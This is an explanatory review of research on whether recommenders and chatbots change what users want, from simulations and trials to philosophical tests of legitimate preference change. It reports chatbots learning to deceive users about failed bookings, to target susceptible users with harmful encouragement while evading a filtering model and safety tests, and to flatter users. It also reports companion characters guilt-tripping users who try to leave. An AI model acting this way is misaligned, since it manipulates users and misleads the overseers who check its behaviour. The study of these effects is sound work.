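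Carroll and colleagues adapted their rule for how preferences change from a theory by the economist Douglas Bernheim and his coauthors, in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, a simulated user considers which tastes to adopt next. She judges the content she expects to see by both her present tastes, weighted at 90%, and the tastes she is considering, weighted at 10%. She tends to adopt tastes that the expected content would satisfy, so someone who expects to see only cooking videos has a reason to start liking cooking.

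Her expectations depend on what she has just seen. The program cubes each type's share of the current list and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If 60% of today's items are about cooking and 40% about travel, she expects 77% of tomorrow's to be about cooking. A recommender can therefore influence her considerably by making its lists lopsided.

The program also made some tastes produce more engagement than others. It represents tastes and content as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite direction. Most users started near 130°. Those whose tastes moved to around 270° chose more consistently, so they picked more items that suited them and produced more engagement.

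With random content, people drifted mostly toward 80°, while the unpenalized long-horizon recommender drove them toward 270°. An item at 270° is worth 1 to a person whose tastes have moved there, but −0.77 to someone at 130° and −0.98 to someone at 80°. This is why the same recommender could score so well on engagement and so badly on the other two measures.

Russell's claim that algorithms gain by making people more predictable was therefore true in this simulation by design. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate preferences would lead reinforcement learning to do so, and that this may not happen in other settings. Their experiment is good evidence that the penalty can work where such manipulation occurs, but it doesn't show how common the manipulation is.

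### Selection can reveal a hidden incentive

A company might try to avoid the problem by training only myopic systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that this can fail if another process selects among those systems. They call an incentive *hidden* if a behavior would improve a system's results but the system wouldn't learn it, even with unlimited training.

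One test is a simple game in which a program chooses between "cooperate" and "defect" at every step. Cooperating loses half a point immediately and gains one point at the next step. A program that always cooperates averages half a point more per step than one that always defects, but a myopic program should defect because it doesn't count the later point.

Ordinary myopic programs almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added an *outer loop*, a second process that periodically replaced the worst 20% of programs with copies of the best 20% (population-based training). Many populations now learned to cooperate, although each program still learned only from its immediate reward. Programs that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier choices, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them. Cooperation emerged more often in larger populations and when the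 outer loop intervened more frequently.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated news recommendation, with 20 recommenders that each served its own copy of the same user population. The outer loop selected the recommenders that predicted clicks more accurately. The researchers programmed the simulated users to become more interested in a topic whenever the recommender put an article about it at the top, and to return more often if they liked that article.

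With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The researchers stress that the simulation was designed so that some drift would always occur, and their finding is that the outer loop increased it. This increase appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, the outer loop reduced drift. The result also depended on the mix of users changing faster than each user's interests.

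After a few hundred steps, nearly everyone using the service was usually the same type of user. A recommender can become more accurate without changing anyone's preferences if the people it predicts poorly leave. A trading app could likewise raise its average number of trades per customer by driving cautious investors away, and to the broker this would look much like success at encouraging people to trade.

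### How far A/B testing resembles the outer loop

Krueger and colleagues' definitions can be applied to A/B tests, which their paper doesn't discuss. A company that tests several versions of its app, keeps the winner and builds the next versions from it is running an outer loop. The versions correspond to the learners, and the length of the test to the interval between rounds of copying.

A/B testing resembles this setup less in other ways. Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000 learners, while a simple A/B test compares two versions. Fifty tests in a row can still select strongly, but an unusual version is less likely to appear in each one. People also design the versions of an app, and they can reject a winning version if they notice that it won for a bad reason.

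A company that judges a test by its final days, perhaps to let the novelty wear off, is more likely to reward lasting changes in customers. Population-based training also scored each learner by its result at the last step of the interval. In the earlier invented example, the quiet version of Denise's app earns more over the whole six-day test, $6.00 to $5.50, but the prompting version earns more on the last day, $3 to $1.

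Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners among different copies of the environment. A learner that works to change one copy then leaves the benefits to the next learner. This made cooperation rare in the game.

A company does something similar when it reshuffles its customers at random before each new test. If a five-day test ends just before the prompted customers start to trade more, both versions in the next test get an equal share of those customers, so neither gains an advantage from the change. But reshuffling does nothing about changes that improve a version's results before the test ends. Context swapping also failed in the news simulation, probably because the copies of the population had become too different from one another.

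A/B testing therefore most resembles the outer loop when tests run for a long time, customers stay with the same version and the company judges by late results. Companies have good reasons to do all three, since short tests can reward clickbait. How strongly A/B testing would select for changed preferences depends on how much real customers change during a test, and simulations can't establish that.

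### Drift without any planning

Some simulated users' tastes change even when nothing in the system selects for that change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item as a number. The chance of a click rises with that number, from 50% when it is 0 to 73% when it is 1. A click raises the user's interest slightly, and an ignored recommendation lowers it.

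This rule magnifies small differences. If each response changes the interest by 0.01, interest that began at 1 will typically rise to about 1.55 after a hundred showings, giving the item an 83% chance of a click. Interest that began at −1 will typically fall to about −1.55, reducing the chance of a click from 27% to 17%. Jiang and colleagues proved that under fairly mild conditions of this kind, a person's interest in an item that the system keeps showing will eventually grow without limit in one direction or the other.

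They compared five recommenders that each chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Tastes changed fastest with the recommender that knew which items' appeal would grow most quickly. The one that knew the user's current interests exactly ranked second, followed by two standard algorithms that learned from clicks while trying out less familiar items. Random recommendations changed tastes most slowly, but still changed them. If users behaved as they do in this simulation, Carroll and colleagues' random baseline would include some influence from the recommender.

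Jiang and colleagues found that a recommender system can slow the drift, or even stop it, by exploring more and constantly adding new items. Prediction markets add new contracts all the time, but this might not help, because the "items" in the model can also be whole categories, and a new basketball contract every night doesn't add a new category.

These users cannot control how recommendations affect them, but *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who have some control. Users who click on everything drift toward the recommendations, while others click less often as their opinions move away from where they began. By choosing how far they are willing to drift, the second group can keep using the platform and still limit its influence. Mollabagher (2025) later extended this work to social networks in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender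 Systems* and found that adjusting in this way can limit a person's drift better than clicking at a fixed rate, at least when everyone else is passive.

One app user told the FCA's researchers that it was better to turn notifications off, which is a similar strategy. But the strategy requires people to notice that they are changing and remember what they used to think, which is hard if the change takes months.

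### Users built from language models

Since 2023, researchers have also built artificial users from large language models, which can respond to the wording and tone of a message. They tried to reproduce filter bubbles with some early systems, such as RecAgent and Agent4Rec, but *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) calls those efforts limited in depth.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger simulation, based on the real Amazon shopping histories of 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys. A language model wrote a profile of each person from their history and then played that person. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender offered every simulated shopper five products, the shopper chose one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the new choices.

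The range of products that each person saw narrowed in most cases. Different people's lists also became more alike, though how much depended on the recommender. By the last round for office products, an average of 22% of all the different products on two shoppers' lists appeared on both lists with one conventional system, compared with 6% with a system based on a language model.

These figures describe what the shoppers saw, not what they wanted. Yang and colleagues let the language model update each shopper's profile every five rounds but told it to keep the original profile as an anchor. The shoppers also had to choose something every time and could not leave. How far their tastes could change therefore depended partly on the instructions, as it had depended on a formula in the older simulations.

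Political opinions are easier to track, because a researcher can ask simulated users for theirs after every message. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026), each user had an opinion between −1 and 1 and a level of stubbornness. Users wrote posts and could revise their opinions after receiving posts from others. Recommendations either added connections between users or showed posts to users outside the author's network. Both methods generally made opinions more extreme and more spread out than they were without recommendations, by up to 0.12 on measures from 0 to 1.

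Yang and colleagues' systems learned to predict the next purchase, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues recommended people and posts by fixed rules based on shared connections or similar opinions. Neither simulation trained a recommender to maximize engagement over time, so they show possible side effects of recommendation but leave open whether a system rewarded for engagement would learn to change users like these.

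The results can also depend heavily on how researchers set up the language models that simulate users. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which networks of these simulated users drifted toward consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias. In another, thousands of simulated users formed their own networks, which became polarized.

Researchers disagree about whether opposing content polarizes people. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that it does. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), which reproduces an earlier simulation of echo chambers, predicts that showing users opposing views will weaken polarization. If users behaved that way, training a recommender on them would not favor the three-phase strategy.

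Someone could use a language model to simulate Denise from her trading history and ask what she would do after six months of alerts. The answer might sound convincing, but checking it would require data on how real customers' preferences change over six months of alerts, and no broker or researcher has published such data.

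## Studies of chatbots that learn from or appeal to their users

In a chatbot, a language model writes every message the user reads, and companies train some chatbots partly on users' reactions. The last of the simulations above used language models to play the users, but researchers have now tested chatbots on thousands of real people, in some cases for several weeks. These trials come closer than the research on trading apps to testing whether software can change what people want.

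### How approval becomes a reward

A company first trains a language model on a large body of text, then adjusts how it responds to people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one method, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One possible signal is users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

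Suppose Denise, the invented trading app customer, asks a chatbot whether to buy a stock that rose 20% yesterday. The chatbot could warn her that the rise is little guide to tomorrow's price, or it could praise her skill at picking stocks. If 4% of users give a thumbs-up to the warning and 6% to the praise, training on those ratings will push the chatbot toward praise, even if nobody at the company wants it to flatter people.

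Robinhood's alert for a 5% price move follows the same rule for every customer, but a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. It can therefore learn to praise users who mention a lucky trade and to be cautious with those who mention a pension, without needing a separate profile of each person. Training can also produce wordings that no designer would have thought to put in an A/B test.

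Users give a thumbs-up after reading a reply, so, as in the dynamic-reward model, a system can get better ratings by changing how they judge the reply. But users usually rate replies within minutes, so the ratings mainly reward influence that works quickly.

Some companies also train chatbots to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Meta also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used those predictions to select training examples.

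Meta tested eight new versions between July 2024 and April 2025, each in a seven-day A/B test. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of its breadth and 19.4% on a measure of its depth. These gains don't show that the characters changed their users, since people may have talked to them more because the models had improved. By the end of the project, the models followed instructions 85% of the time, up from 59%.

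### An early experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a chatbot would learn from users whose approval it could win by harmful means. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, received positive or negative ratings, and was trained on the results.

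| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so more users tried it |
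| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

These behaviors emerged within a few rounds of training. The researchers found similar results with Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Only the third case closely resembles user tampering, because the chatbot influenced what the person did and then benefited from how she felt afterward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot exploited wishes and opinions the users already had. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training on approval can make a chatbot manipulate users than that such training changes what users want.

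Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers also tried making only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from background details and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when those details did not describe the users as gullible.

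Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the other 980 approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that encourages everyone gets 20 approvals, and one that gives everyone sound advice gets 980. One that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets all 1,000. A company that checked 50 random conversations would expect to find only one with a susceptible user.

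Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix standard safety data into the chatbot's training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a company using those tests might have wrongly concluded the problem was solved.

Second, they had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking conversations. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filtering model detected this subtler tactic less reliably.

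Like the recommender simulations, the experiment can't show how many real people would respond this way. It also can't show what a chatbot would learn over months. Most training covered only one or two exchanges, and attempts to optimize over up to ten were too unstable to produce clear results.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested a more typical reward signal, a preference model that had learned to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. A preference model predicts which replies people would prefer, and its scores can serve as the reward in training. The researchers used 360 artificial prompts that invited a chatbot to do things like make a moral decision for the user, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of problematic replies much. This broader signal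 therefore did not favor harmful influence as strongly as approval had in the 2024 simulation, but it did not reliably discourage it either. The test only selected among existing replies, so it doesn't show what a model would learn over many rounds of training.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

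The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings probably contributed, but the company did not isolate their effect.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

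This episode is better evidence than the simulation that user approval can reward flattery, because it involved real users of a widely used product. It also shows that an A/B test can fail to catch the problem, since people may prefer the flattering version. OpenAI described how the model behaved but did not report whether the model had changed its users.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might reduce the reward for quick flattery but, as with YouTube's longer horizons, it could also reward slower kinds of influence. For example, a person who has come to depend on a chatbot might report being very satisfied with it.

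### Companion apps borrow from games

Companion apps let people talk to an AI character that plays a friend or romantic partner. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five of the most popular in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script through each app before and after paying for a subscription, and the team recorded features that might manipulate users.

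Many of these features resemble those of trading apps:

- **Daily rewards.** Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. Linky put this reward on the screen that sold subscriptions.
- **Notifications.** Linky and Paradot paid users in the same currency to turn notifications on.
- **Rankings and levels.** Linky had leaderboards of users. It, Replika and Paradot also assigned levels to a user's relationship with a character, and reaching a higher level could unlock more "intimacy".
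- **Games of chance.** Linky let users spend currency on random draws for cards of varying rarity.

The daily rewards have much the same purpose as Robinhood's cash management waitlist, where customers lost their place if they stayed away. Companion apps can also use the character itself to bring people back. Some sent worried messages when a user had been away. When the researchers said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, most characters responded with sadness or asked them to defend the decision. Unlike a price alert, which gives Denise a financial reason to return, these messages could make her feel guilty for leaving.

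Like the Massachusetts complaint, this study is good evidence of how products were designed, but not of how they affected users. Rauh and colleagues did not measure whether daily rewards made people talk to the characters more, or whether anyone came to want AI companionship because of these rewards. They also could not tell whether the companies had trained the characters to discourage people from leaving, since a language model might do this only because it was playing a partner in a breakup.

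### Signs of lost autonomy in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, to estimate how often a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that wasn't really theirs, or act against their own values. To protect privacy, they had Claude rate the conversations and summarize common patterns. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the findings describe models in use in late 2025.

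Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

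These figures measure the risk of harm, not how often it occurred. A person who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may be letting it make an important decision, or may know what she wants to say and need help with the wording. The researchers therefore also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting people. In another 0.018%, users had done something they seemed to recognize as out of character. Some had sent messages written by Claude and later said things like "it wasn't me".

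The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, the category closest to a changed preference, but their method would probably miss most such cases. They could examine only one conversation at a time, and they relied on signs such as regret, while someone whose values had gradually changed might be happy with the result.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. When users had acted against their own values, the share was well below average. Ratings therefore seem to be a poor way to detect harm that the user hasn't noticed. But users in risky conversations may have been more inclined to give positive ratings, and the researchers could not see how those users would have rated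 a more cautious reply.

The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, since the models, the people who gave ratings, or their willingness to discuss personal problems may have changed. Randomized experiments avoid this problem.

### What flattery does to judgments and intentions

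In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often, on average, than people did. They then tested the effects of such endorsements in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse or to disapprove of what the person had done. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

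These results cover only how people judged one conflict and what they intended to do about it, measured immediately after a single conversation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot disapproved of what people had done. Its criticism may have made them more willing to apologize, which would explain part of the difference.

In another of the experiments, participants read a reply to an imagined conflict. The researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but its flattery influenced their judgments just as much. Telling users that they are talking to an AI may therefore do little to protect them.

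In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about personal choices that might be unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

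People generally preferred to seek personal advice from friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale for users of the flattering chatbot than for users of the neutral one, a small effect of 0.19 standard deviations. Users of the flattering chatbot also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). But they spent about as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them.

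The first result has a simpler explanation than a change in preferences. The researchers asked whether people would seek advice from the particular chatbot they had been using, and someone given a more pleasant chatbot could reasonably be more willing to return to it even if their preferences stayed the same. The difference also appeared early and persisted, which fits this explanation better than a preference that grew over three weeks.

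The lower social satisfaction is harder to explain this way, because it concerned people's lives outside the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling almost as well understood by a chatbot as by other people made human company seem less satisfying by comparison. If so, flattery may have changed people's standards for human company. But the result was exploratory and the difference was small, so other researchers should try to reproduce it.

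In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots, without labels. More than half (54.6%) most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. A company that used brief comparisons to choose between chatbots would therefore probably choose the flattering one, as OpenAI did in 2025.

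Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in 2026, but every version used a November 2024 release of GPT-4o. The results show how people respond to that model's flattery but don't measure how much newer chatbots flatter users.

### Wanting more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from *wanting*, the motivation to seek it out. A person can have one without the other, as when a smoker craves cigarettes that she no longer enjoys. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could happen with chatbots.

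Researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions of Llama-3.1-70B using a *steering vector*, which directly adjusts a model's internal calculations. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in building a relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version and to either emotional or political conversations.

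The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five measures use 100-point scales, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points* |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points* |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points* |
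| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points* |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations |

The warmer chatbots were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations increased in both groups, slightly faster with the warmer chatbots. So wanting rose on average while liking fell. But most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to saying goodbye.

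Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency. This does not mean that 23% became dependent. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether each measure had risen or fallen, so small random changes could put many people in this group. The comparison between chatbots is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

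The increased intention to seek AI companionship is the best evidence from these trials of a changed preference. The researchers measured it before and after the four weeks and asked about AI companionship in general, so the restaurant explanation is less convincing. But a change in beliefs could also explain the increase. Someone who expected a chatbot to be dull company might have found that it wasn't, and so planned to seek more AI companionship.

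Kirk and colleagues also did not test whether the increase lasted after people stopped using the chatbot. They did follow up with 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, and found no significant effect on their intentions a month later. Following up with the people who used a chatbot for four weeks would show whether repeated use has a more lasting effect.

Moderately warm chatbots were the most engaging and produced the most attachment and the most interest in future companionship, while the warmest version put some people off. A company that adjusted its chatbot's warmth only to make conversations more engaging could therefore reach the level that most increased demand for AI companionship, even if its system never planned beyond the current conversation.

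## Arguments about which preference changes are wrong

Even if a follow-up experiment found that a trading app had given its customers a lasting taste for volatile stocks, that would not by itself show that the app had wronged them. Teachers give students a taste for poetry, advertisements give people a taste for a brand of coffee, and Denise, the invented customer, could have picked up trading from a friend. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, because every design makes some actions easier than others and so affects what people come to want. Some products, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, even exist to change people.

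Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. It is hard to find a test that sorts real cases into these categories. One could judge a change by what the person wanted earlier, whether she approves later, what she would have wanted without the system, her meta-preferences (her preferences about her own preferences), or how the influence worked. Each of these tests gives the wrong answer in some cases.

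### What the person wanted before

The simplest rule is to respect the preferences a person had before the system influenced her. Denise wanted an index fund in January, so the app should not make her want volatile stocks.

But people often have good reasons to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served only Charlie's initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

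We can also stop having a reason to satisfy an earlier desire even if that desire was not mistaken. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career. He then lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry mattered less. If past desires still gave us reasons to act, he would have a strong reason to write poems even though he no longer wanted to. He thinks most people would find that hard to believe.

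Parfit treats a change of values differently. Someone who gives up a desire because she now rejects the ideal behind it can reasonably ignore the old desire, unless she sees her change of mind as a corruption. She can equally dismiss values she expects to hold in the future but now considers worthless. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values risk and spontaneity but predicts that in twenty years he will value security and status. Parfit thinks the young man must give priority to the values he accepts now.

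This reasoning supports Denise in January, if she thinks gambling with savings is foolish and doesn't care whether she will later disagree. It supports her equally in June, when she thinks her old caution was timid. Parfit asked what is rational for a person to do at a given moment, so a regulator can't use his answer to choose between her January and June views.

One could side with the earlier or the later Denise, depending on which knows more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this works when people change because they have learned something. If Denise has discovered that she enjoys following companies, her June preferences are better informed. But when someone's values have drifted or transformed without such learning, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones.

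### Whether the person approves afterward

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging people toward better choices, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that this means the judgment a person would make after the nudge, with time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no errors of reasoning. This test deals well with passing impulses. If Denise buys a stock because of an alert and would regret it on reflection that evening, the alert fails the test.

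A person's later approval is a poor test of a nudge that changes their values. Pettigrew describes someone who would rather remain child-free but knows that, if he adopted, he would love the child and prefer life as a parent. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad of it afterward. Yet the government would have pushed him toward a life he didn't want and relied on the adoption to make him want it. A system that can change people's values can likewise produce the approval that is supposed to justify the change.

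Kanwal and Tran's proposal includes a similar condition, "reflective endorsement", which they assess by the person's preferences at the end of the process. This condition has the same weakness, but they would also limit both manipulation and conflict between a person's short-term wants and long-term values. The limit on inner conflict would rule out an app that tempts a committed saver every lunchtime, but not one that turns her into a contented gambler, who may have no inner conflict.

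People may also approve of their situation because they have given up on the alternatives. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only the satisfaction of wants matters, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. Elster asks why social choices should be judged by whether they satisfy people's wants, when the process that shaped those wants may already have settled the choice. Philosophers call wants that adjust to what is available *adaptive preferences*.

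Suppose Denise loses most of her savings trading options on an app and later decides that she never really cared about retiring early. Her contentment may be genuine, but it is poor evidence that the app didn't harm her.

### Asking both before and after

An obvious fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. The reluctant father would have said no beforehand, so the nudge would fail this test. But Pettigrew gives a second case, in which a person expects to like parenthood slightly more than a child-free life, adopts, and then finds both prospects bleak. The table shows how much each person values the two lives, using numbers Pettigrew made up for illustration.

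| Person and time | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after he becomes a parent, so a nudge toward it passes a test based on his preferences at those times. But the nudge takes him from a life he valued at 120 to one he values at 12.

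Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's present and future selves before comparing the options. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, the unhappy parent's score for adopting is ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for remaining child-free, so the nudge fails this test. The happy parent's score for adopting is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, more than the 12 for remaining child-free, so the nudge passes, although Pettigrew introduced it as one that seems wrong.

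Whether a nudge passes depends on the weight given to the future self. The happy parent's nudge passes if that weight is more than about 3%, and the unhappy parent's passes if it is less than about 7%. Pettigrew says that people may choose their own weights within certain moral limits, but acknowledges that outsiders will struggle to discover those weights and that some people have not settled on any.

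This method also gives companies an incentive to intensify their customers' future liking. As long as the future self counts for something, a company could pass the first half of the test by making that liking intense enough. An app that made Denise adore trading would pass, even if one that made her mildly fond of it might fail.

### What the person would have wanted anyway

A third approach compares a person's preferences with those she would have developed without the system. It allows for growing up and changing one's mind, and it doesn't count approval that the system produced as evidence in the system's favor. The simulation that penalized a recommender for shifting users' preferences applied this standard, using random recommendations to represent the absence of the system.

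Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind that penalty promising but the execution lacking. Nobody naturally encounters a random selection of content. A person who saw random stocks every morning might become more interested in obscure companies than she would have been without the app.

Finding a better baseline is difficult. Without Robinhood, Denise might have used a rival app with the same features, bought a fund through her bank or spent the money on lottery tickets. Each would have led to different tastes, and none is obviously the natural baseline. When Carroll and colleagues modeled clickbait, they had to decide what a news site would show by default. They chose ordinary news and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

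Even a perfect baseline would have no special moral authority. People's preferences without the system may already have adapted to unfair circumstances. Someone who grew up believing that investing was for richer people might never have wanted to own shares. An app that changes her mind moves her away from her natural preferences, but she may be better off. A person already drifting toward compulsive gambling would continue to do so without the app, and a system that had to follow her natural development could not try to help her.

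### Wants about wants

Ashton and Franklin argue that these approaches fail because they all leave out the user's meta-preferences. An app's recommendations might lead two customers to start to enjoy following the stock market. One had always wished she found finance interesting, while the other dreads becoming like his father, who checked prices at dinner. A causal model would describe both changes in the same way. Only the customers' meta-preferences show that the first welcomes the change and the second does not.

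Ashton and Franklin distinguish four cases by whether a person likes something and whether she is glad about that. A "guilty pleasure" is something she enjoys but wishes she didn't, while a "righteous pleasure" is something she is glad to enjoy. She can also dislike something and be unhappy about that, as with exercise, or dislike it and be glad she does. Engagement data would not distinguish guilty from righteous pleasures, since people click on both.

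Their approach also counts it as a harm when a recommender traps someone in preferences she wants to leave behind, which penalties for preference shifts do not address. If Denise would like to enjoy saving, an app that preserves her current tastes is failing her, even though it hasn't changed them.

In practice, Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users for consent. A film's age rating and content warnings let viewers avoid films that might affect them in ways they don't want, and a recommender could similarly warn people how an item might change their preferences. It could also tell a user what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is right. A broker would find the second suggestion much easier, because to warn Denise that six months of alerts tend to give people a taste for risk, it would have to know whether they do.

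A recommender might still change people's meta-preferences before asking for consent, and the answers people give before they start using an app can also be a poor guide. The woman who learned that investing was not for people like her may sincerely wish never to become interested in it. Her meta-preference has adapted to her circumstances, just as the fox's taste in grapes did, and respecting it would keep her out of the market. Meta-preferences add information that the other tests lack, but they aren't enough to determine whether a change is legitimate.

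### How the influence works

The remaining test is how a preference change came about rather than what resulted. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper about aligning AI with people's changing moral judgments, argues that we need to understand what caused the changes to decide which ones an AI system should follow. A person's later choices may reflect a view she has worked out more fully, or they may just be inconsistent.

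On this approach, influence is suspect if it is hidden or works without giving the person anything to think about. That explains why a teacher who argues for a poem seems different from an advertiser who plays a jingle. The test is also practical because a regulator can examine how a feature works without knowing what its users will want next year.

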